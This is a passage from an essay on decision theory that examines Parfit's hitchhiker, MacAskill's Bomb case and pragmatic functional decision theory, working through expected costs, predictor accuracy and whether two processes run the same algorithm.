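He also needs to know how likely she is to take someone like him, and her record is a poor guide. Suppose she leaves behind every refuser, along with 30% of payers, whom she misjudges. Everyone she takes to town pays, so her record looks perfect, but it doesn't show that a payer has only a 70% chance of being taken. (He should still be a payer, because an expected loss of about $300,000 is better than a certain loss of $1,000,000.) Predictor A's record has the same gap, since when A leaves the large box empty, nobody finds out what the agent would have done with a full one. An observer can check all of a straight predictor's forecasts against what the agent did, but checking the driver's forecasts about the hitchhikers she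 rejected would require bringing some of them to town and seeing whether they paid.

Even a complete record couldn't establish that the driver was perfect, because a driver who makes one mistake in 10,000 judgments has an even chance of getting about 6,900 in a row right. If the hitchhiker somehow knows that she never makes a mistake, it becomes hard to say what she is predicting. A hitchhiker who always refuses to pay never reaches town, so asking what he would do there means assuming both that he is in town and that he isn't. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so we could prove both that he would pay and that he wouldn't.

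Leong considers giving the driver a tiny chance of error. The driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if it is 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. If she draws 120, we can easily imagine that she had drawn 1 instead and that the refuser was now in town, refusing to pay. Refusers would lose an average of $999,900. But an agent may want to act differently depending on whether the predictor is perfect or only nearly so. The driver would then be predicting what the agent would do in a slightly different perceived problem.

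Alternatively, the driver could ask whether it is logically coherent for this hitchhiker to be in town. Leong can't see what, concretely, a hitchhiker would have to do to make that incoherent. A commitment not to pay in an impossible situation hardly seems to commit the hitchhiker to anything. All impossible situations are also logically equivalent, so an agent that responded directly to situations would have to respond to all of them in the same way.

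In Leong's solution, the driver predicts how the hitchhiker would respond to an *input*. He describes three sequences of observations the hitchhiker might have. All begin in the desert; one stops there, one continues with arrival in town, and one continues with being left behind. Each sequence also includes the statement of the problem, as if an oracle had told the hitchhiker the rules. A fixed procedure *f* converts each sequence into a number that stands for the world the sequence describes. The hitchhiker's decision procedure *d* takes this number and returns an act. Because its input is a number and not a world, *d* returns an act even if no world of that kind could contain this hitchhiker.

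The driver predicts what a refuser would do by giving his procedure the sequence *o* that a payer would observe on reaching town. The output, *d*(*f*(*o*)), is "don't pay", so she leaves him in the desert. This is consistent even though the refuser never reaches town, because the prediction depends only on what his procedure would return if it received *o*.

Leong later realized that updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT, already worked in much the same way. An agent using UDT follows the policy that looked best before it received its present evidence. *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong's follow-up, explains that predictors in this theory forecast how an agent responds to inputs, not how it behaves in situations. Every agent must respond to an input somehow, even if it does nothing or crashes. But the method works only when an agent is kept out of a situation because of its responses.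 If the driver picked up only agents running one particular program, she would leave a hitchhiker behind because of his program, not his responses.

Because the input includes the rules, the driver has to account for what the hitchhiker believes about his problem. If he falsely believes that she takes everyone to town, he might refuse to pay, even though he would have paid had he known how she chose her passengers. To predict him correctly, she has to include that false belief in the input. What he would do in town may also depend on other details, such as whether the drive was friendly or silent. If so, the driver has to decide which kind of drive to assume in her prediction.

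### Does an impossible percept mean anything?

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong applies the same idea to transparent boxes. An agent that faces predictor A and sees the million can deduce that it will take one box, since otherwise a perfect predictor would have left the large box empty. It seems pointless to ask what the agent should do when only one act is consistent with what it knows. Leong suggests that we erase the information that the box is full and compare how much different agents get, whatever they see. Agents that take one box on seeing the million get $1,000,000, and agents that always take both get $1,000. But we can't calculate the second figure without knowing what A predicts a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, which a two-boxer never sees. Leong again handles this by having A predict the agent's response to an input.

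Others think that an agent can have a real choice even when it can deduce what it will do. Suppose a perfect predictor cooks dinner for the agent and serves only dishes that it expects the agent to eat. If the predictor serves something the agent hates, the agent can deduce that it will eat the dish. The agent should still have a policy of refusing dishes it hates, because then the predictor will never serve them. On this view, in the words of the MIRI exchange's title, decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. Leong objects that whatever is actually happening must be consistent, so an agent can't make its present situation inconsistent. It can only have a policy that keeps it out of some situations. Both sides would give the agent the same advice about dinner, so they disagree only about how to describe a decision.

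A more serious objection, from a commenter on *A Short Note on UDT*, is that it isn't clear what an impossible input means. Inputs may mislead the agent about the situation in which it receives them. If we treat an observation only as an index for looking up an act, we throw away the agent's understanding of the world. The commenter grants that inputs are easier to describe than impossible situations but thinks they are harder to reason about in unexpected cases.

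Leong replies that the index isn't arbitrary, because every agent that can reach town interprets the relevant sequence of observations as meaning that it is in town. We can use that interpretation when we ask how a refuser would respond. This works for the hitchhiker because payers do reach town. It is less convincing when no agent could be in the situation the input describes. Leong's example is "What if the 1000th digit of Pi were even?" If the digit is odd, no agent has ever been in a world where it is even, so there is no interpretation to borrow. Leong acknowledges that in such cases his method avoids the contradiction but gives little indication of how to solve them.

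We could instead let agents reason about impossible situations directly, using a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Leong doubts that this would help, because some agents can't reason this way and there are probably several such logics to choose from. He suspects that any justification for choosing one of them would ultimately depend on how agents respond to inputs.

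Inputs also don't solve FDT's problem with logically impossible suppositions. The driver can use them to work out what a refuser would do, but a payer who follows FDT still has to suppose that his own procedure returns "don't pay". Leong proposes that the payer instead imagine replacing his procedure with an otherwise similar one that returns "don't pay" for this input, but he leaves open what "similar" means.

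An agent's own reasoning can also serve as an input. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* asks how reading a predictor's letter differs from finding evidence of your future choice in your own deliberation. Suppose an agent facing the ordinary closed box notices that it is about to take only that box. If it trusts the predictor, it can infer that the box is almost certainly full. It is then in nearly the same position as an agent looking at a full transparent box, and may be tempted to change its mind and take both boxes.

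## What does the note in the Bomb case tell the agent?

In the Bomb case, an agent learns what a predictor expects it to do. Doing the opposite would be fatal, yet FDT appears to recommend it. The philosopher William MacAskill introduced the case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), and critics of FDT still rely on it.

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left holds a live bomb, and the agent will certainly burn slowly to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to predict which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right and left it empty otherwise. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the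 universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict its actions again, so it has no reputation to protect.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes Left, knowing that it will burn. It reasons that if its procedure returned "Left", the simulation would also have returned "Left", so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100.

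### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any plausible decision theory must respect. The principle, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, is that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. The agent in front of the bomb doesn't need to calculate expected values, because its choice is between paying $100 to live and dying.

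The blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). The agent knows when it chooses that taking Left will not benefit it, and the blogger considers it irrelevant that being disposed to take Left would have helped it in other circumstances. He adds a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep and a predictor wakes only the people it expects to cut off a leg thirty years later. Someone who has been awake for thirty years gains nothing by cutting off a leg, but a follower of FDT would do it.

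Defenders of FDT answer that going Left is the best policy. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a writer called Heighn points out that all but one in a trillion trillion agents who go Left keep both their lives and their $100, while agents who go Right nearly always pay. Heighn quotes another commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's argument to calling airline passengers morons because their plane crashed. Said Achmiz, who argued with Heighn at length, thought the comparison didn't apply because the agent knows about the bomb, while the passengers didn't know their plane would crash.

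Vaniver has a better argument against Guaranteed Payoffs. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. The agent owes $1 if it loses and receives $2 if it wins, but the predictor pays the $2 only if it expects that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that has just lost is certain that paying will cost $1 and gain it nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires it to refuse. The predictor foresees this, so an agent that follows the principle gets nothing even when it wins. An agent that would pay averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs would be left in the desert for the same reason.

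The critics already accept that an agent can end up worse off by following Guaranteed Payoffs. MacAskill would assess dispositions and acts separately, so an agent could be right to become a payer even though each payment was the wrong act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests a similar division. It treats FDT's strange recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self, which it considers separate from decision theory. The coin bet therefore doesn't refute Guaranteed Payoffs, though it shows what an agent can lose by following it.

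Both sides have so far assumed that they know what problem the agent is in. Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, thinks a decision problem should always come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. We can then compare how well different agents do under that construction. MacAskill describes the situation the agent faces but only part of how the agent got there.

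### What did the simulated agent see?

An accurate simulation has to give the simulated agent the same percept as the real one, including the note, so the predictor must write the note before she runs the simulation. She can't decide whether to place the bomb until the simulation is over. She would have written the same note whatever the simulated agent did, so the note is no evidence of whether there is a bomb. Several readers of Bentham's Bulldog's essay raised this problem in 2026.

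Suppose the boxes are closed, so the note is the agent's only direct evidence of a bomb. If the agent goes Left after reading it, the simulated agent almost certainly went Left too, in which case Left is empty and the note is false. If the agent goes Right, the note is true. A follower of FDT would go Left, and so would a follower of EDT who understood this, because going Left would be almost conclusive evidence that there was no bomb. With the boxes closed, this is an ordinary Newcomb problem with a frightening note added, and it gives us no special reason to reject FDT.

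But MacAskill's boxes are open, so the agent can see the bomb for itself, which raises the same question about the bomb as about the note. A commenter on MacAskill's critique considers a simulation in which Left looks empty. The simulated agent would take Left, since it is free and harmless, and the predictor would leave the real box empty. If the real agent sees a bomb, the predictor must have made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. She never examined how the agent would respond to a bomb, so that response can't have affected what she did, and a follower of FDT pays the $100 like everyone else.

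To get the disagreement that MacAskill wants, the predictor has to simulate the agent reading the note and seeing the bomb, and then decide whether the real agent will find them. A construction from the 2026 discussion does this. If the simulated agent goes Right, the note is correct, and the predictor leaves both it and the bomb. If the simulated agent goes Left, the note would be false, so the predictor leaves neither. In the first version, she then ran a second simulation without a note, but another reader noticed that she could simply leave Left empty. This construction makes the predictor counterfactual, because the simulated agent reads a note that the real agent may never receive.

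The predictor needs the option of leaving no note. If she always had to leave one, no honest note would be correct for an agent that does the opposite of whatever it reads, like the contrary person choosing between M and N. A commenter on Heighn's defense observes that a predictor who always announced her prediction honestly couldn't guarantee an error rate as low as the one in the Bomb case.

In the repaired case, a disposition to go Left protects the agent, just as a firm that would never pay a ransom gives extortionists no reason to attack it. But the disposition doesn't protect an agent that has already found a real bomb. When Achmiz asked what would physically happen if the agent took the box containing the bomb, Heighn replied that the agent would live, because "the bomb was never there to begin with". That describes what usually happens to agents disposed to go Left. The rare agent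 that finds the bomb and goes Left will die, as Heighn acknowledges elsewhere in the exchange.

Another commenter thinks the two sides had different problems in mind. Achmiz assumed that the scene was really happening, whereas a defender of FDT holds that whether it ever happens depends on the agent's policy. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) offers a related defense by arguing that the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. The calculations below set that possibility aside and assume that the agent cares only about what happens to the real agent.

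### How sure must the agent be?

Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as death. If the agent is certain that the repaired story is true, going Left on reading the note has an expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴, because the agent encounters the bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake. Going Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is the better policy if D is less than $10²⁶.

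No one has ever handled a sum of money close to that. If we set D at $10 million, roughly what US government agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death, going Left costs a hundredth of a quadrillionth of a dollar on average. An agent that puts an infinite value on its life would still go Right, but it should also refuse to cross a road for $100, because crossing carries some risk of death.

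Suppose the agent isn't certain of the repaired story. It gives that story a credence of q and gives 1 − q to a rival story in which the note and the bomb are there whatever the agent's policy is. Perhaps someone planted a bomb for every visitor and made up the simulation, or perhaps the predictor ran no simulations and always predicted Right. One participant in the 2026 discussion noticed that a predictor who always predicted Right would be extremely accurate. Everyone who believed her note would go Right, including followers of FDT, because their policy would have no effect on the bomb.

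This table shows the agent's expected costs under each story when D is $10 million. In the first row, the boxes are closed. In the second, the agent takes Left if it sees that Left is empty.

| How the note and bomb got there | Policy: Left on reading the note | Policy: Right on reading the note |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor wrote the note before the simulation and gives it to every agent | $10⁻¹⁷ | $100 |
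| The simulated agent saw an empty Left box and no note | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10⁻²² |
| Repaired story: she leaves note and bomb only for agents who would go Right | $10⁻¹⁷ | $100 |
| Rival story: the note and bomb are there for everyone | $10,000,000 | $100 |

The second row favors Right, but by an amount too small to matter when the agent chooses its policy in advance. Only the rival story makes going Left expensive. An agent that divides its credence between the repaired story and the rival one has these expected costs:

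- Left: q × D × 10⁻²⁴ + (1 − q) × D
- Right: about $100

When D is $10 million, the first term is negligible. Left is better only if (1 − q) × $10,000,000 is less than $100, so 1 − q must be below 1 in 100,000. An agent that is 99.9% confident in the repaired story should go Right, because going Left would cost it an average of $10,000.

This calculation follows FDT, because in the rival story the bomb would have been there whatever the agent's procedure output. An agent who follows FDT but has even a modest doubt about the set-up therefore makes the same choice as one who follows CDT.

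The predictor's accuracy is almost irrelevant. If she made one mistake in a billion predictions instead of one in a trillion trillion, going Left would cost only a cent more on average. The agent's doubt about how the bomb got there matters far more. Going Left makes sense only if that doubt is below about $100 divided by D, the dollar value of the harm the agent would suffer there. If Left carried a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb, the agent could go Left with a doubt of nearly 1 in 10. If Left held the bomb and the agent valued its life at $1 billion, the doubt would have to be below about 1 in 10 million.

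### What the agent learns by reading it

So far we have compared policies using the agent's beliefs before it reads the note. Suppose its doubt is exactly 1 in 100,000 and it is disposed to go Left. According to the repaired story, the chance that it would ever find the note and the bomb was 10⁻²⁴. According to the rival story, it was bound to find them. To update its odds, the agent multiplies the prior odds for the rival story by the ratio of those two probabilities:

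10⁻⁵ × (1 / 10⁻²⁴) = 10¹⁹

After the agent reads the note, the odds are about ten billion billion to one that the rival story is true and that the agent's willingness to go Left never protected it from anything. The agent could still think the repaired story more likely than not only if its initial doubt about that story was less than one in a trillion trillion.

An agent disposed to go Right learns almost nothing about the set-up from the same note. It would find the note and the bomb under either story, so its odds stay at 100,000 to 1 in favor of the repaired story. Two agents with the same prior beliefs and the same percept should therefore reach opposite conclusions about their problem, provided each knows its own disposition.

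The note is also evidence about what an agent is disposed to do, if the agent isn't sure. Someone who believed the repaired story and hoped to be the kind of agent that goes Left might conclude, on finding the bomb, that they were going to lose their nerve and go Right. They would then have less reason to think the story was false. But they can't conclude this and still firmly expect to go Left.

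One commenter on MacAskill's critique saw the main point without doing the arithmetic: "It is more probable that you are misinformed about the predictor." The commenter would take Right. Achmiz also thought the agent should question what it had been told. He would rather trust his eyes about the bomb than a claim about a dead predictor's record.

The hitchhiker is in a different position. When he reaches town, he has received what his willingness to pay was supposed to get him, and his arrival is what he would expect if the driver takes only people who will pay. In Bomb, an agent disposed to go Left finds a bomb there, which its disposition was supposed to prevent. Achmiz drew a similar distinction when Heighn asked whether he would pay the driver. He said he would, because the hitchhiker has been given his life, whereas the agent in front of the bomb has been given nothing.

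An agent whose doubt is above 1 in 100,000 should go Right whether it uses its beliefs from before or after reading the note. If its doubt is below that but well above one in a trillion trillion, its earlier beliefs favor Left and its later ones favor Right. MacAskill's case then also raises the question of whether the agent should stick to a policy after learning that the reason for adopting it was almost certainly false.

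### Can MacAskill stipulate certainty?

Critics can reply that the case rules out this doubt. MacAskill specifies how the predictor works and how often she errs, and he stipulates that the agent is certain what each act would bring about. An agent that wonders whether someone has lied to it is therefore in a different case.

MacAskill can stipulate both the facts of the actual problem, including the bomb and how the predictor decides where to put it, and what the agent believes. If the agent is absolutely certain of the repaired story, no observation can make it doubt that story, so when it reads the note it concludes that the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. FDT's policy calculation then favors Left, and a defender of FDT has to accept that the agent should burn. The defender can't avoid this by pointing out that a more ordinary agent would have doubts.

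But MacAskill can't make the agent's certainty reasonable by stipulating it. Whether it is reasonable depends on the agent's evidence, and it is hard to think of evidence that would be good enough. A commenter on Heighn's defense says that nothing would convince them that a predictor had a 10⁻²⁴ chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that, we would need about three trillion trillion trials without a mistake. At one trial per second, this would take about seven million times the age of the universe.

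The agent could instead study the predictor's methods and calculate how often they should fail. The chance that it had miscalculated, or that somebody else had left the note, would still limit its confidence in the answer. Those chances are much greater than one in a trillion trillion.

The agent doesn't need that much evidence to prefer Left as a policy, since a total risk of 1 in 100,000 is low enough when D is $10 million. About 300,000 trials without a mistake might be enough, but trials in which agents read the note and went Right don't help, because those agents would have found the bomb under either story. The trials must involve agents who would have gone Left on reading the note, and who found no note and no bomb. These trials have the same gap as the driver's record, because anyone would take an empty box. To identify the agents who would have gone Left on reading the note, an observer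 would have to inspect their reasoning or test them separately with a convincing fake.

MacAskill anticipates the objection that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of an empirical claim. The first of his two answers is that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence. Perhaps the agent's evidence does include the fact that there is a bomb in Left, because the agent can see the bomb. That is all it needs to apply Guaranteed Payoffs. But FDT recommends Left because the predictor wouldn't have put a bomb there if the agent's procedure had returned a different answer, and the agent can't see that by looking into the box.

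His second answer is that we could replace Guaranteed Payoffs with a similar principle for agents who are nearly certain. This helps the principle but weakens the counterexample to FDT. Under both the revised principle and FDT, an agent that is 99.99% sure of everything in MacAskill's description should go Right. FDT recommends Right because a doubt of 1 in 10,000 is ten times too large for Left to be the better policy. The principle and FDT conflict only if the agent is more confident than that about the predictor.

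Critics can avoid this difficulty by lowering the stakes. A commenter on MacAskill's critique complains that the case exploits our poor judgment about tiny chances of horrible outcomes, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and the agent's doubt about the set-up is 1 in 1,000. The agent could have good evidence for both figures. Going Left then costs about $11 in expectation and going Right costs $99, so a follower of FDT goes Left.

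If such an agent finds the note and the fine, it should think the predictor has probably made a mistake. The odds are about ten to one against the rival explanation, so the agent has no strong reason to think it has misunderstood its problem. It also knows that going Left will cost it $900 more than going Right. This version is much less shocking than MacAskill's, but FDT still conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs, and a reasonable person could hold the agent's beliefs.

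## What if the agent is wrong about how the prediction is made?

In the Bomb case, the agent's doubt about how the bomb got there mattered far more than the predictor's accuracy. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows FDT can know the options, the payoffs and the predictor's record, and still lose almost a million dollars because it is wrong about how she makes her predictions.

Suppose the predictor either runs a perfect simulation of the agent or tests for the gene that goes with taking both boxes. As before, an agent that follows FDT takes one box if it believes she runs the simulation and both if it believes she tests for the gene. This table shows what happens when its belief is right and when it is wrong.

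| | She really runs a simulation | She really reads a gene |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agent thinks she runs a simulation and takes one box | $1,000,000 | Contents of the closed box ($1,000 less than it could have had) |
| FDT agent thinks she reads a gene and takes both boxes | $1,000 ($999,000 less than it could have had) | Contents of the closed box plus $1,000 |
| CDT agent takes both boxes, whatever it thinks | $1,000 | Contents of the closed box plus $1,000 |

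An agent that mistakes a gene reader for a simulator takes only the closed box and loses $1,000, since its choice doesn't affect what the box contains. The opposite mistake costs $999,000, because the simulation makes it too and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

The CDT agent's $1,000 from the simulator is a loss of $999,000 according to FDT but not according to CDT, since the box was already empty when the agent chose. The correspondent quoted by MIRI suspected that people's mistakes about strong predictors lie in how they formalize the problem, and that their decision theories are fine. That fits the FDT agent's losses well, because the agent applies the same rule in both rows and only its description of the predictor differs. It doesn't fit the CDT agent, which takes both boxes however well it understands the predictor.

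### When a possible link is worth $1,000

An agent that isn't sure how the predictor works can weigh the two mistakes against each other. Let M be the prize, K the sure sum and q the agent's credence that there is a real link, meaning the prediction would have matched whatever the agent's procedure returned. If there is no link, the closed box is full with probability b whatever the agent does.

- One box: q × M + (1 − q) × b × M
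- Both boxes: K + (1 − q) × b × M

The terms containing b cancel, so the agent should take one box if q is greater than K/M. With the usual sums, this threshold is 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure it faces a gene reader should still take one box, because it gives up $1,000 for a 1% chance that its choice determines whether it gets $1,000,000.

The standard sums favor one-boxing unusually strongly. Bentham's Bulldog uses a prize of $2,000 and a sure sum of $1,000, which raises the threshold for one-boxing to 50%. A mistake in either direction then costs $1,000, so the agent should act on whichever account of the predictor it finds more likely.

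Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the link without removing it. If a linked predictor is right a fraction *a* of the time, whichever act she is predicting, then taking one box raises the chance of a full box by 2a − 1. The agent should therefore take one box if q × (2a − 1) is greater than K/M. For a predictor who is right 60% of the time, the threshold for the agent's credence in the link is only 0.5% in the usual problem. With the smaller prize, no credence is high enough, because even an agent certain of the link would give up $1,000 for an expected gain of $400.

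This kind of weighing is central to *pragmatic FDT*, a pared-down version of the theory. Its author wants to keep FDT's advice without having to say what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. The agent decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth. This is its baseline.
2. It looks for likely links between its own decision process and other processes in the world.
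3. For each link, it finds the policy that would do best if the link were real, and weighs the result by the probability that it is. If the link isn't real, the agent has acted in a world that doesn't respond to its policy.
4. It adopts the best policy it has found if that policy beats the baseline. Otherwise it does what CDT recommends.

Taken literally, these steps don't always give the K/M threshold. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the closed box is 50% likely to be full, so in step 1 it values taking both boxes at $501,000. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $500,000, which is more than $501,000 only if q is above 0.2%, twice K/M. The threshold is too high because the $501,000 figure leaves out the possibility that the predictor is a simulator, who would have left the closed box empty for a two-boxer. To get the right threshold, the agent has to value both acts over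 the same set of possibilities.

The agent also has to add up the probabilities of the different ways its choice could be linked to the prediction. Suppose there is a 0.06% chance that the predictor ran a simulation and a separate 0.06% chance that she worked through a written model of the agent's reasoning. An agent that considers these possibilities one at a time takes both boxes, because neither reaches the 0.1% needed to justify taking only one. But the contents of the box would follow its choice in either case, so the total probability is 0.12%, which is enough. Both repairs are easy and leave the idea behind the theory intact.

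Step 2 is the hard one. The agent is supposed to judge whether two processes compute the same thing using the methods people already use. It can be confident about an exact copy of itself, or about the same code running on another machine. It can be less confident about two programs written differently for the same task, such as two ways of sorting a list. If it can't see inside a process, it can test both processes on a wide range of inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. If a predictor cites her record, the agent can insist on randomized trials, in case she is only exploiting a correlation like the one with the gene.

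Trials to distinguish a simulator from a gene reader should randomize what people have reason to do. If we put $2,000,000 in the open box for a random half of the participants, nearly everyone in that half will take both boxes. A simulator's forecasts will change for that half, while a gene reader will find the gene equally often in both halves. Having people choose by coin toss won't separate the two predictors, because a simulator who models people's reasoning can't foresee a coin toss any better than a gene reader can. An agent that finds no link after an honest search falls back on CDT.

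### From nationality to simulation

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor who goes by the agent's nationality, knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Pragmatic FDT recommends that agents of either nationality take both boxes. The closed box will contain $1 million for a Scot and nothing for an English agent, whatever they choose, so taking both boxes gains either of them an extra $1,000. According to pragmatic FDT, a Scot who still takes one box is mistaken about how the prediction is made. Scots who understand how it is made take both boxes and get $1,001,000, the best possible result.

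If her opinion of Scots is fixed, this is right. But it matters how she formed that opinion. Suppose she surveyed earlier Scots who reasoned just as this agent does. If the agent's procedure had returned "take both", theirs would have too, and she would have learned that Scots take both boxes. In that case, the one-boxing Scot hasn't misread her. Demski, in his comments on MacAskill's draft, describes a weaker link of the same sort. Suppose 10% of Scots, including the agent, grew up reading a fairy tale that influences how they choose. When the agent imagines choosing differently, it should imagine those Scots choosing differently too. If 80% of Scots take one box and the predictor goes by the majority, a switch by those 10% won't change her forecast, so the agent should still take both.

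A human predictor with a good instinct for people is harder to classify. Her prediction depends partly on how the agent decides, but her instincts are limited. The agent would like her to know, "I'll take one box if you're sharp enough to see that I will, and both if you aren't", but this is hard to convey without saying it. Pragmatic FDT suggests that the agent will usually take both boxes and that she will usually have predicted this.

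With the usual sums, that verdict is hard to reconcile with the threshold. Taking one box is better if doing so raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the predictor only has to be slightly sensitive to the agent's choice. The agent should take both boxes if she is reading only its general character, which this one decision wouldn't change, or if the prize is small. If the prize is $2,000 and the guaranteed amount is $1,000, she would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one box to be the better choice, and few people judge strangers that well.

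An agent should take one box if the predictor fully simulates it. If the agent can recognize the simulation, it should take both boxes in reality, though a 0.1% chance of mistaking the simulation for reality is enough to cancel the gain. The advice therefore changes from two boxes to one as the predictor becomes more capable, and back to two once the agent can tell the simulation from reality.

MacAskill thinks that cases like predicting from nationality undermine the main motivation for FDT. A predictor might go by the agent's past behavior, or paint the open box the agent's favorite color, knowing the agent will struggle to leave that box behind. She need only do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, and in most such problems she isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to show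 the merits of taking one. Demski answers that it isn't clear anyone should want to take one box against such crude predictors. A problem can count as a Newcomb problem for EDT but not for FDT.

MacAskill's examples also differ in whether the predictor's evidence is related to how the agent reasons. This agent's nationality isn't, but its past choices are if it faced the same boxes and used the same decision procedure. A follower of FDT could therefore reasonably take one box against a predictor who relied on a record of such choices, even if the predictor had never modeled anyone's reasoning.

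### Sudden switches

MacAskill also objects that a tiny change in the predictor can flip FDT's advice. He starts with a physical process S that, like the lesion, tends both to make people take one box and to put money in that box. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose that S affects the money only through another person, who examines S, sees that it will make someone take one box, and fills the box. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one box, and he finds it arbitrary that a go-between who might barely understand what she is doing should make such a difference. He adds that we could instead make S itself gradually more complicated and more like an agent, and at some point a minute physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

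The go-between is the easier case. If she looks only at S, she is a gene reader, and a follower of FDT should take both boxes against her, just as it would against S alone. She creates a link only if she bases her forecast on something that would have been different had the agent's reasoning reached a different conclusion. Vaniver makes a similar point in a comment on MacAskill's critique.

Vaniver doesn't see why it should count against a theory that its advice switches suddenly as the situation changes gradually. Someone choosing between two hotels will switch abruptly if the price of one gradually rises far enough, and someone deciding whether to insure against an accident will switch when the risk passes a certain point. Demski adds that CDT's advice also switches suddenly. If a coin flip determines which of two causal structures the agent is in, slightly changing the coin's bias can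 reverse what CDT recommends.

These comparisons help only if the choice depends on some quantity that changes smoothly, as the price of the hotel does. In FDT, that quantity could be the amount by which taking one box raises the chance of a full box. Suppose we gradually improve a predictor, so that this figure rises from zero. At 0.1% the two acts are equally good, and at 0.11% taking one box is better by $100, so the advice changes where the choice matters least. The threshold also moves to 50% if the prize is $2,000 and the sure sum is $1,000, so it doesn't mark the point at which a mechanism becomes sophisticated enough to count as a predictor.

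But the figure might not rise smoothly. If FDT treats a link as all or nothing, one more component in S could raise the figure from zero to nearly 100%, making taking one box better by almost $999,000. An agent unsure about the link wouldn't notice, since its credence could rise gradually, but FDT's advice to an agent that knew all the facts would still change abruptly. To avoid this, FDT would have to allow links that come in degrees.

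Ordinary statistical correlation comes in degrees, but FDT can't use it. Bentham's Bulldog considers an agent that asks how rich it would expect to be if it learned that its algorithm takes one box. This agent would also take one box against the gene reader, because learning that its algorithm does so would make it more confident that it lacked the gene. It would then be following EDT, but choosing from an earlier point of view.

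### Are two calculators running the same algorithm?

FDT requires subjunctive dependence, the relation between two calculators working out the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with coincidence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. They leave open how an agent should identify subjunctive dependence.

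MacAskill argues that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process runs until someone chooses an interpretation. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none and omits it wherever ours shows one. The foreign calculator may work out each sum and then reverse the sign, or it may run the same algorithm as ours in a notation that marks positive numbers with a minus sign. The physical process is the same on either reading. MacAskill thinks this applies to simulations of agents too. With enough freedom of interpretation, some part of the US economy might be running the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes.

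If he is right, the FDT rows of the table at the start of this section make no sense. There would still be facts about what the predictor did, but no fact about whether this amounted to a link. A follower of FDT therefore couldn't be mistaken about whether its actual problem contains a link.

Pragmatic FDT doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. It asks whether someone can construct a translation between them. Let *f* be the function that takes the first process from inputs to outputs, and *g* the corresponding function for the second. The processes match if there are translations *s* for inputs and *t* for outputs such that, for every relevant input x,

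g(s(x)) = t(f(x))

For the calculators, *s* leaves each sum alone and *t* reverses the sign, so the calculators match regardless of what the minus sign means to their owners. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog reaches the same conclusion using David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. Likewise, it doesn't matter if a simulation of the agent reports its choice as "deux boîtes". A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that the agent only has to compare the case where it says "one box" and the simulation says "une boîte" with the case where they say "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". The predictor fills the box in the first case and leaves it empty in the second, however the choices are labeled.

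This deals with the calculators, but a translation can be too easy to construct. We could translate "takes both boxes" as "has the gene" and "takes one box" as "lacks it", and the match would hold 99.9% of the time. But the match must hold for *every* relevant input, which rules out the gene, since putting $2,000,000 in the open box changes the agent's choice without changing its genes. The same requirement rules out a case from Bentham's Bulldog, in which an algorithm checks people for the lesion and then damages the health of those who have it. The algorithm's output doesn't vary with anything the agent is told. One can always find something in the US economy that matches a choice already made, but nobody has produced a translation that would keep working for new inputs.

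The requirement also helps with a puzzle from Bentham's Bulldog about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's opponent has been psychologically identical to it until now, and the opponent defects. It seems that the agent should defect too, but then the two are running the same algorithm, so it should cooperate. Cooperating would mean that they are running different algorithms, so it should defect. This reasoning is circular only because it treats this one choice as determining whether the players are linked. If the link depends on how they respond over a range of inputs, the agent's current choice doesn't affect whether they are linked. If they are, the agent will defect as well, and by FDT's standards both have chosen badly. If they aren't, defecting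 is right.

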